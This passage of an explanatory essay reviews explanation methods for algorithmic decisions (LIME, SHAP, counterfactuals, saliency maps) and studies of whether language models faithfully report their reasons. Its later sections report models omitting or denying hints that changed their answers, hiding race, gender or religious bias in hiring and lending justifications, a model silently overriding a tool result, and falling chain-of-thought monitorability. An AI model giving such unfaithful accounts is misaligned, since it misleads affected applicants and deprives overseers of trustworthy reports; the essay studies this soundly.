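In 2021, Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found the same illusion in medicine across five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants thought they understood a human provider's medical decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them less willing to use the algorithm. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use it.

These results support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that people demand more of algorithms partly because they overestimate how transparent humans are. They don't show that people are entirely wrong to feel they understand humans better. Even after trying to explain the process, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter higher than their understanding of the algorithm, and someone who has interviewed people may well know something about how recruiters think. The ratings measure confidence,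 which the experiments did not check against what judges or radiologists do. The results also don't show which standard to change. Someone who discovers that they never understood judges might demand less of algorithms or more of judges.

### When people have to give reasons

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, find that the duty to explain a decision in American law varies a great deal, even between two decisions by the same judge. Bonezzi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that judges, recruiters and doctors have no obligation to explain how they make decisions.

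| Decision-maker | What the law usually requires |
|---|---|
| Judge sentencing a criminal | An explanation, so that the defendant can find and challenge mistakes |
| Judge deciding whether to grant a hearing | Little or no explanation |
| Jury | Nothing, and nobody can make jurors explain why they believed a witness |
| Government agency | A public explanation of a new policy, but for a single decision usually just enough to show that it was not arbitrary |
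| Private employer | Nothing, unless there is evidence of discrimination |

Federal credit law makes lenders an exception among private firms by entitling every refused applicant to the main reasons for the refusal. Juries are exempt from giving reasons, partly because jurors who had to answer to the public might choose a popular verdict over a legally correct one. Another justification is that challenges to their reasoning would swamp the courts.

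Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. The need for suspicion is a serious obstacle for job applicants. A person with a black-sounding name who gets no reply from one employer has no evidence of discrimination. Statistics on everyone the employer rejected could force it to explain itself, but the applicant doesn't have them.

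A duty to give reasons also does not require that those reasons be the ones that actually led to the decision. An appeal court can check whether a sentencing judge's stated grounds are lawful and justify the sentence, but it cannot check whether the judge was influenced by how well groomed the defendant was.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues would, for now, require AI systems to be able to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a person. This would stop companies from avoiding a duty to explain by using a machine instead of staff. They think such explanations are usually feasible, because a legal explanation mostly has to show which factors mattered and whether changing one would have changed the result, and engineers can often determine this by probing the model from outside.

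They also compare how well people and AI systems can explain decisions. People can explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, and can respond to an unexpected question, but their explanations may be inaccurate and they feel social pressure. An AI system can repeat a decision exactly and isn't subject to social pressure, but its developers have to decide in advance what to record and which concepts it should be able to explain. For example, if they never recorded applicants' ages, they can't easily find out later whether the system was using other information as a substitute for age.

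The experiments on self-explanation cast doubt on the assumption by Doshi-Velez and colleagues that people have the advantage of storing what they need to explain a decision while they are making it. A doctor can probably remember which test results they looked at, but may never have known that the patient's manner affected the diagnosis. The comparison between people and AI systems also assumes that engineers probe the system from outside, so it doesn't cover language models that describe their own reasoning.

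### A direct comparison

Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict decisions. Such a study could use a bank's loan officers and an opaque model trained on its records. Researchers would give both several hundred invented applications and randomly vary the debts, late payments, names, photographs and order of the files. The officers would have to believe the applications were real, or they might behave better than usual.

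Because the details vary at random, the researchers could measure how much each one influenced each officer. Suppose late payments reduce an officer's approval rate by 30 percentage points and an untidy photograph reduces it by 15. If the officer mentions only late payments, the explanation is correct but leaves out a third of the combined effect. The researchers could score the model's post-hoc explanations in the same way. They could also apply Zerilli's test by giving readers both sets of explanations and comparing how well they predict the officers' and the model's decisions on new applications. Some of these applications should set a respectable reason against a disreputable one, for example by pairing a spotless payment record with an untidy photograph, because readers would predict those decisions badly from an explanation that was merely plausible.

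Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that the researchers should also ask the officers beforehand what the bank taught them to look for, and ask outsiders to guess what influenced the officers' decisions. If the outsiders identify the influences as accurately as the officers do, the officers' explanations come from shared rules instead of self-knowledge. The explanations could still be accurate enough for applicants, but the bank could get the same information from its manual.

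To test Peters's argument, the researchers would require a random half of the officers to give reasons for their decisions and ask the others to explain theirs only at the end. All of the officers would assess new applications a week later and again after several months. If Peters is right, the officers who gave reasons early should follow their stated reasons more closely in later decisions, including when an untidy photograph gives them a motive not to. The researchers should repeat the whole study with other kinds of decision and other methods of explaining models, because a loan officer with a manual may explain decisions much better than a recruiter who relies on an interview.

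## Whether explanations of complex models are faithful

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation, three of the best-known ways to explain a complex model, all work by running the model on altered cases. A lender could use any of them to find reasons for a refusal, but the three methods would not always give the same ones.

### Approximating the model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a model can be very complicated overall but behave simply around a single case. A lender would use it in four steps.

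1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, each with some of its features removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the predictions, usually one that adds a fixed amount for each of a few features.

LIME looks for the formula with the lowest value of

mismatch with the model near this case + complexity of the formula

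The amounts in the formula are the explanation. The features are words in a text and patches in a photograph, and LIME greys out the patches.

The invented lender has only four possible files. If LIME gives them equal weight, the best formula starts at 0.10 and adds 0.30 for each problem. Its score is off by 0.10 for every file, including the refused applicant's, which it scores at 0.70 instead of 0.80. If LIME instead gives no weight to the file least like the applicant's, the one with neither problem, the best formula adds 0.50 for each problem and matches the other three files exactly. But that formula starts at −0.20, so it gives someone with neither problem an impossible probability of default. The importance LIME assigns to debt therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood it uses, which somebody has to choose.

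Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple formula may fit badly if the model is complicated even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random choice of altered copies as another source of uncertainty.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The lender starts from a baseline, such as an applicant with neither problem, and switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the prediction when its turn comes. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages the credit over every possible order. The credit for input i is

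φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs there are only two orders.

| Order | Credit to debt | Credit to late payments |
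|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.10 (from 0.20 to 0.30) | 0.50 (from 0.30 to 0.80) |
| Late payments first | 0.50 (from 0.30 to 0.80) | 0.10 (from 0.20 to 0.30) |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

The two credits add up to 0.60, the rise in predicted default from 0.20 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of dividing the credit meets three conditions: the credits add up to the change in the prediction, a missing feature gets none, and a feature never loses credit when the model is changed to rely on it more. Their proof does not determine which baseline to use. SHAP usually starts from the average prediction, which represents a prediction made without any information about the applicant.

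### Searching for a change that would help

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell imagine telling an applicant that a lender refused them because their income was £30,000, and would have approved the loan if it had been £45,000. To find such a statement for a complex model, a computer looks for an altered file x′ with a low value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

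The first part penalises predictions that miss the desired one, y′, and the second penalises differences from the applicant's real file, x. The computer raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two files by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This method tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

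The measure of distance greatly affects whether counterfactuals are realistic. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they ignored the different scales of the inputs, one counterfactual gave a student an earlier grade average of −1.6. Adjusting for scale produced realistic grades.

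The loan refusal has two counterfactual explanations, one about the applicant's debt and one about the late payments. The lender can confirm that both are exactly true by running the model once for each.

Counterfactual explanations can still leave out important factors. In the law school example, some counterfactuals changed black students' race to white, which is evidence that race affected the predictions for those students. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result. If a lender's letter mentions only debt, the applicant can't conclude that nothing else counted against them.

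### Correct explanations that differ

SHAP attributes 0.30 of the prediction to the applicant's debt, but removing the debt lowers the prediction by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, and reverses the refusal. The same is true of the late payments. The 0.30 and 0.50 figures are both correct. The two reductions add up to 1.00, more than the total rise of 0.60, because each includes the increase that occurs only when the applicant has both problems. SHAP divides that increase between the debt and the late payments.

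Confusing the two figures could harm the applicant. If they took 0.30 to be the benefit of paying off the debt, they would expect a new score of 0.50, at which this lender would still refuse the loan. They might then decide not to pay off the debt, although doing so would get them the loan.

SHAP's answer also depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline prediction | Credit to debt | Credit to late payments |
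|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither problem | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Applicant with high debt only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Applicant with late payments only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average of all four kinds of applicant, in equal numbers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the debt-only baseline, the explanation attributes the entire difference between the two applicants to late payments, because both have high debt. The first row explains why this applicant is riskier than someone with a clean record. The second explains why the lender refused this applicant but approved someone else with high debt. Neither explanation is more faithful than the other, so a lender should state which comparison it is making.

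American lenders face this choice when they write refusal notices. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the official commentary on US credit law gives two examples of how to select the main reasons. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a version of SHAP that uses an approved applicant as the baseline. The invented lender approves three of its four kinds of applicant, so a one-reason notice could name either debt or late payments, depending on which approved applicant the lender chose as the baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that credits that add up exactly do not show that the baseline was appropriate.

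### Tests on models with known workings

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they already know how the model works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models to classify reviews of books and DVDs using at most ten words from each review. Their explanation method, LIME, found more than 90% of the words these models used.

Another test had more mixed results. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from about 442,000 people in the United States to predict who had had a heart attack. One of their models was additive, so they could calculate exactly how important each input was and use this to check the rankings from SHAP and LIME. A general-purpose version of SHAP put about 86% of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples, and about 94% with 500.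 LIME never got above about 81%, and only about six of its ten most important inputs were in the true top ten. These rankings cover the model as a whole, so they don't show how often either method would give an individual patient the wrong reason.

Results also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored faithfulness on a scale where random explanations get about 0 and perfect ones get 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality. SHAP did about as badly in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), where its importance ranking of a language model's internal features had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with their measured effects. Both methods are clearly better than guessing, but a lender would need to test them on its own model before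 relying on them to write refusal letters.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model. People often judge these maps by eye, and a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on what the model has learned.

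The first test replaced a neural network's weights with random numbers, from the last layer backwards, until the network had lost everything it had learned. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network to memorise the wrong answers. Both tests compared the resulting maps with those from the properly trained network. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

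Two methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model. Maps from a third group of methods were harder to judge by eye. They still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had become random, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original maps. A doctor who saw such a map over an X-ray could easily believe that it showed how the network had reached its answer.

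The tests have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained more than one object and only one determined the label. One failure therefore doesn't show that a method is useless for every purpose. Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, not that it highlights the right things.

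### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools that explain models' predictions, and 21 had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. They first used a neural network that took in seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, perhaps because there were 20 facts to rank. They disagreed even more about news articles, where most pairs put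 fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

However, some pairs of methods consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, like the two figures for the applicant's debt. This would matter less if users knew what each method measured. But when Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

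*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more often. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but two tools can agree and both be wrong about the model.

Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan. SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest inputs similarly across models, but its rankings of the others varied greatly. Two similar applicants could therefore get different reasons if one applied before retraining and the other after. Each reason might still be faithful to the model that produced it, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

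*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose applicants with large debts nearly always have large monthly repayments too. One model might rely mainly on the debts, and an equally accurate one mainly on the repayments. If the lender switches between them, the ranking must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid both problems only by leaving the two inputs unranked. This would often be the best choice for a refusal letter, because the lender could truthfully tell applicants that their borrowing, including their debts and repayments, counted against them.

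### What SHAP cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an applicant's debt can have a positive SHAP value even when owing less would not lower the predicted risk.

| Debt | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| £0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £9,000 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| £10,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
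| £11,000 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Because debt is the only input, SHAP attributes the full rise in predicted risk, from 0.20 to 0.50, to debt, so debt's SHAP value is 0.30 in both models. But paying off £1,000 would lower the applicant's predicted risk under model A and raise it under model B. Nobody could tell from the SHAP value which model the lender was using.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is that the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The second is that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the credit it would get by itself. SHAP has both, and so does another popular method called integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions about the model:

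- The input can take a range of values, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model is flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in another way further off, as most neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the credit for an input can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model responds to small changes in that input. The credit can take any value depending on how the model behaves far from the applicant, even if its behaviour near the applicant stays the same.

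The theorem does not apply to the invented lender, whose inputs are both yes-or-no facts, or to models that simply add up a fixed amount for each unit of each input, which SHAP describes correctly. It is also about the worst case, so a method could fail for some possible models and still work well for those that developers build.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would increase a neural network's prediction, and if the network was sensitive to that input at all. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. This is strong evidence against using SHAP values as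 advice on what to change.

They recommend the simpler approach of running the model many times on the change in question. For example, a hospital might want to know whether small changes to ten pixels of a watermark affect a diagnosis. If the model's output never changes abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender with one question about one applicant would usually need far fewer runs.

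All these tests assume that the people using the tools are honest. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can deliberately make explanation tools produce misleading explanations of a model.

### Finding a spurious cue

The best defence of these methods is that an approximate explanation can be good enough for a narrow purpose, such as detecting that a model relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. The researchers showed its answers for ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

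| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students saw the same photographs twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time anyway. But the improvement is large, and LIME did not need to measure the importance of snow precisely to produce it.

In a more realistic case from the same paper, a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in many message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. After the researchers removed many of these words and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 89% on the original messages but rose to 69% on the web pages.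 Anyone who chose between the two versions by their accuracy on the original messages would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

An explanation used in this way is only a lead for developers to check. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from examples where the suspected cue points to the wrong answer, and measures how often the model follows the cue. For the wolf model, developers would compare how often it mistakes a husky for a wolf in photographs with and without snow. If the explanation was wrong, the check would show no difference, and the developers would have lost little time.

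The defence is weaker when an explanation shows nothing suspicious. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images. When the model misclassified an image without the patch, a saliency map could not reveal the cause, because there was no patch to highlight. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that SHAP can give zero credit to an input that strongly affects the prediction. A regulator could reasonably open an investigation because an explanation pointed to race, but should not end an investigation just because race was missing from the explanation.

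### Testing what an explanation claims

Researchers score faithfulness in many ways, and the scores often conflict. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes a deliberately absurd saliency map that outscored the best real methods on existing measures. Part of the problem is that most measures delete parts of the input, which can produce images unlike any in the model's training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

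Shanklin and colleagues give a better account of why the scores conflict. An explanation that simply names debt could mean that the model would not have refused the applicant without the debt, or that the debt alone was enough for a refusal. One common measure tests the first claim by removing the named inputs, and another tests the second by removing everything else. A second invented lender, which gives a score of 0.80 to anyone with either problem, shows how one claim can be true while the other is false.

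| Prediction for the applicant with both problems | Original lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| With the full file | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After removing the debt | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| After removing everything except the debt | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Would the lender have approved the loan without the debt? | Yes | No |
| Was the debt alone enough for a refusal? | No | Yes |

"Debt" is a faithful explanation for the original lender under the first measure and for the second lender under the other. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a measure that suits the explanation's purpose instead of looking for a single correct one. They would have an auditor decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. In American lending, the law's purposes can help with these choices. Refusal notices are meant to discourage discrimination,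 so they have to give the actual basis for the decision. They are also meant to help applicants improve, which is a reason to compare refused applicants with people who got loans.

A convincing test of a lender's explanations would begin with the letters that tell applicants why they were refused. The lender would write each reason as a checkable claim, such as "we would have approved this loan if your debt had been lower". An independent auditor would then change the debt in a large sample of files, run the model, and count how often the claim was true. The auditor should use realistic changes and include files that the lender did not use to develop its explanations. If the letters rank the reasons, the auditor should also check whether higher-ranked reasons have larger effects, measured against the stated baseline.

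This would be stricter than Zerilli's predictive test. An auditor would reject an explanation that cited race if the model used only age and criminal history, even if race helped people predict the scores.

Auditors should test the explanation tool as well as the letters. They could train some models to rely on a known cue, such as the applicant's postcode, and others to ignore it, then see whether the tool can tell them apart. Without the models that ignore the cue, a tool that always reported reliance on postcode would pass the test.

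## Whether language models report their own reasons

A loan officer who asks a language model why it refused an application gets sentences about debts and late payments, much like those a colleague would give. These are easier to read than the list of numbers LIME or SHAP produces, but they are still a post-hoc explanation and can be convincing without being faithful to how the model reached its decision.

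### How a model writes a reason

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It then adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a lender's model receives an application and outputs "refuse". If the loan officer asks why, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the decision, but from a longer text containing the application, the decision and the question. Because it was trained on explanations that people wrote, it will probably give a sensible reason. Some activations from the earlier steps are still available, so the reason may contain real information about how the model reached the decision, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

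Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call models with extra training in producing it reasoning models. The model reads this text as it produces the answer, so the text can affect the answer, much as working on paper helps a person multiply large numbers. But each word comes from a calculation that the text doesn't show. When a model judges an application, a fact in the application can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

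Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where a model's explanation differed from its calculation. Researchers at the company traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

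Anyone can get 95 by carrying the 1, so that explanation justifies the answer, but it does not accurately describe how the model did the sum.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model reports its reasons faithfully without looking inside it. They add something to the prompt that influences its answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

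Chen and colleagues tried the same idea on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing a hint they had used.

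Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Of the cases where this happened, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7%, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

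A keyword search also showed that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but some of the gap may arise because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a refused applicant who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence.

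*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if the hint leads the model to a better argument, which determines the answer. It is less convincing if the model would have produced an equally fluent argument for whatever answer the hint suggested. Anthropic researchers observed something like this when they gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint. Claude worked backwards from the hinted answer and filled in steps that led to it.

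None of these tests covered the most capable models of late 2026, so the public must rely mostly on what developers disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its reasoning is less useful for checking what it is doing. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish faithfulness scores and let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning, because nobody can check the scores without that access.

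### Unstated bias in hiring and lending

The same method works on decisions more realistic than exam questions with planted hints. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to choose candidates for interview. They used real résumés and changed only details that signalled race or gender, such as names. They also told the models not to discriminate.

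In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models favoured women over men and black candidates over white ones. The racial preference was the opposite of the one Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among human employers.

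Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications. The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision, and found no mention of either there.

Requiring models to give reasons changed some decisions. Three commercial models given details about Meta had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no, but no measurable gap when they had to reason first. The bias returned when the instructions also limited interviews to the top 10%. Writing out reasons may therefore improve some decisions, but employers can't rely on it.

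Karvonen and Marks knew which biases to look for, whereas *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for them automatically. The program uses language models to suggest factors that might affect a decision and to write versions of each application with and without each factor. It then looks for changes in the decision that mostly go in one direction, because random changes should roughly cancel out. If adding a factor to 1,000 loan applications turned 60 refusals into approvals and 23 approvals into refusals, there would be 37 more approvals overall, raising the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

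The program found an effect of this size when Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications that included a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when it refused one, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other. Either explanation would look sound by itself, like the letter in the imagined case of Sam and the bank.

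Across seven models and three tasks, the search also found that Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing influenced models that did not mention them. Earlier manual studies had not covered these factors. But the models cited many of the factors that influenced them. Of the model-factor pairs that did not count as unstated biases, 83% were ruled out because the model had cited the factor.

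### Reasons that help predict decisions

An incomplete reason can still be useful if it helps people predict other decisions, as Zerilli's test requires. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much it helps. They gave 18 models questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted how each model would answer a similar question that differed in at most two facts, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is

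(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they correct 6 of every 20 wrong predictions and score 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so each model's explanations improved accuracy, but most wrong predictions remained.

Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests a model's explanations of itself contain some information that an outsider couldn't guess. Nisbett and Wilson found little sign of this in people, whose explanations hardly differed from outsiders' guesses.

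However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models gave the wrong answer after reading them. The good average scores also don't rule out hidden bias. If religious bias changes four in 100 of a lender's decisions, it barely affects the average, so explanations that never mention religion can still help predict most of the decisions.

### Whether models can detect their own internal states

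Researchers can test self-knowledge more directly if they control the internal state that a model is supposed to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations in response to a request about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

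With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuinely introspective report:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state it describes.
- The model did not infer it by reading its own earlier output.
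- It comes from an internal representation of that state, not just a tendency to say the injected word.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition. Lindsey also warns that the models may have invented the rest of their answers, such as descriptions of how the injected thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong. When asked, Claude wrote that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which an experimenter could change to make it claim a choice it had not made.

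*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines where this ability comes from. It reports that a version of Google's Gemma that had only learned to predict text claimed to detect a concept about 40% of the time, whether or not one was present. Models could tell the difference only after further training, which included learning to prefer some answers to others. Training models to refuse requests seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

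In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a more precise task. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". The models located it 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of components influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and another influenced which position it named. Interfering with the first group could suppress the report even when the second still supplied the location, so an influence can be detectable inside a model without appearing in its answer.

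Zou and colleagues cite critics who think such results may show only a general ability to detect anomalies, or that the injections make some models more likely to answer yes to anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses "introspection" in a narrow sense and does not claim that models have a dedicated capacity to monitor themselves. Even if the critics are wrong, noticing an artificial change is very different from knowing which of 40 facts about an applicant led to a refusal.

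### Checking reasons against a model's internals

Researchers can also check a stated reason by changing the model's activations and seeing whether the decision changes. In the hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks found patterns in several open models' activations that distinguished black from white candidates and men from women. They then adjusted these patterns so that every candidate was at the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. This is strong evidence that information about race and gender had affected the decisions, although the models they checked never mentioned either in their written reasons.

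This method works only if someone already suspects a particular factor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. One language model translates activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

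The researchers used this method to investigate a case where Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a result. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already calculated 491 and used that figure instead of the tool's. A separate method of tracing the calculation supported this account.

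The second method was important because the descriptions often contain false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that appeared at several points in the text. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read. They had no record of what it was "thinking" to compare with the descriptions, so the descriptions can themselves be unfaithful explanations.

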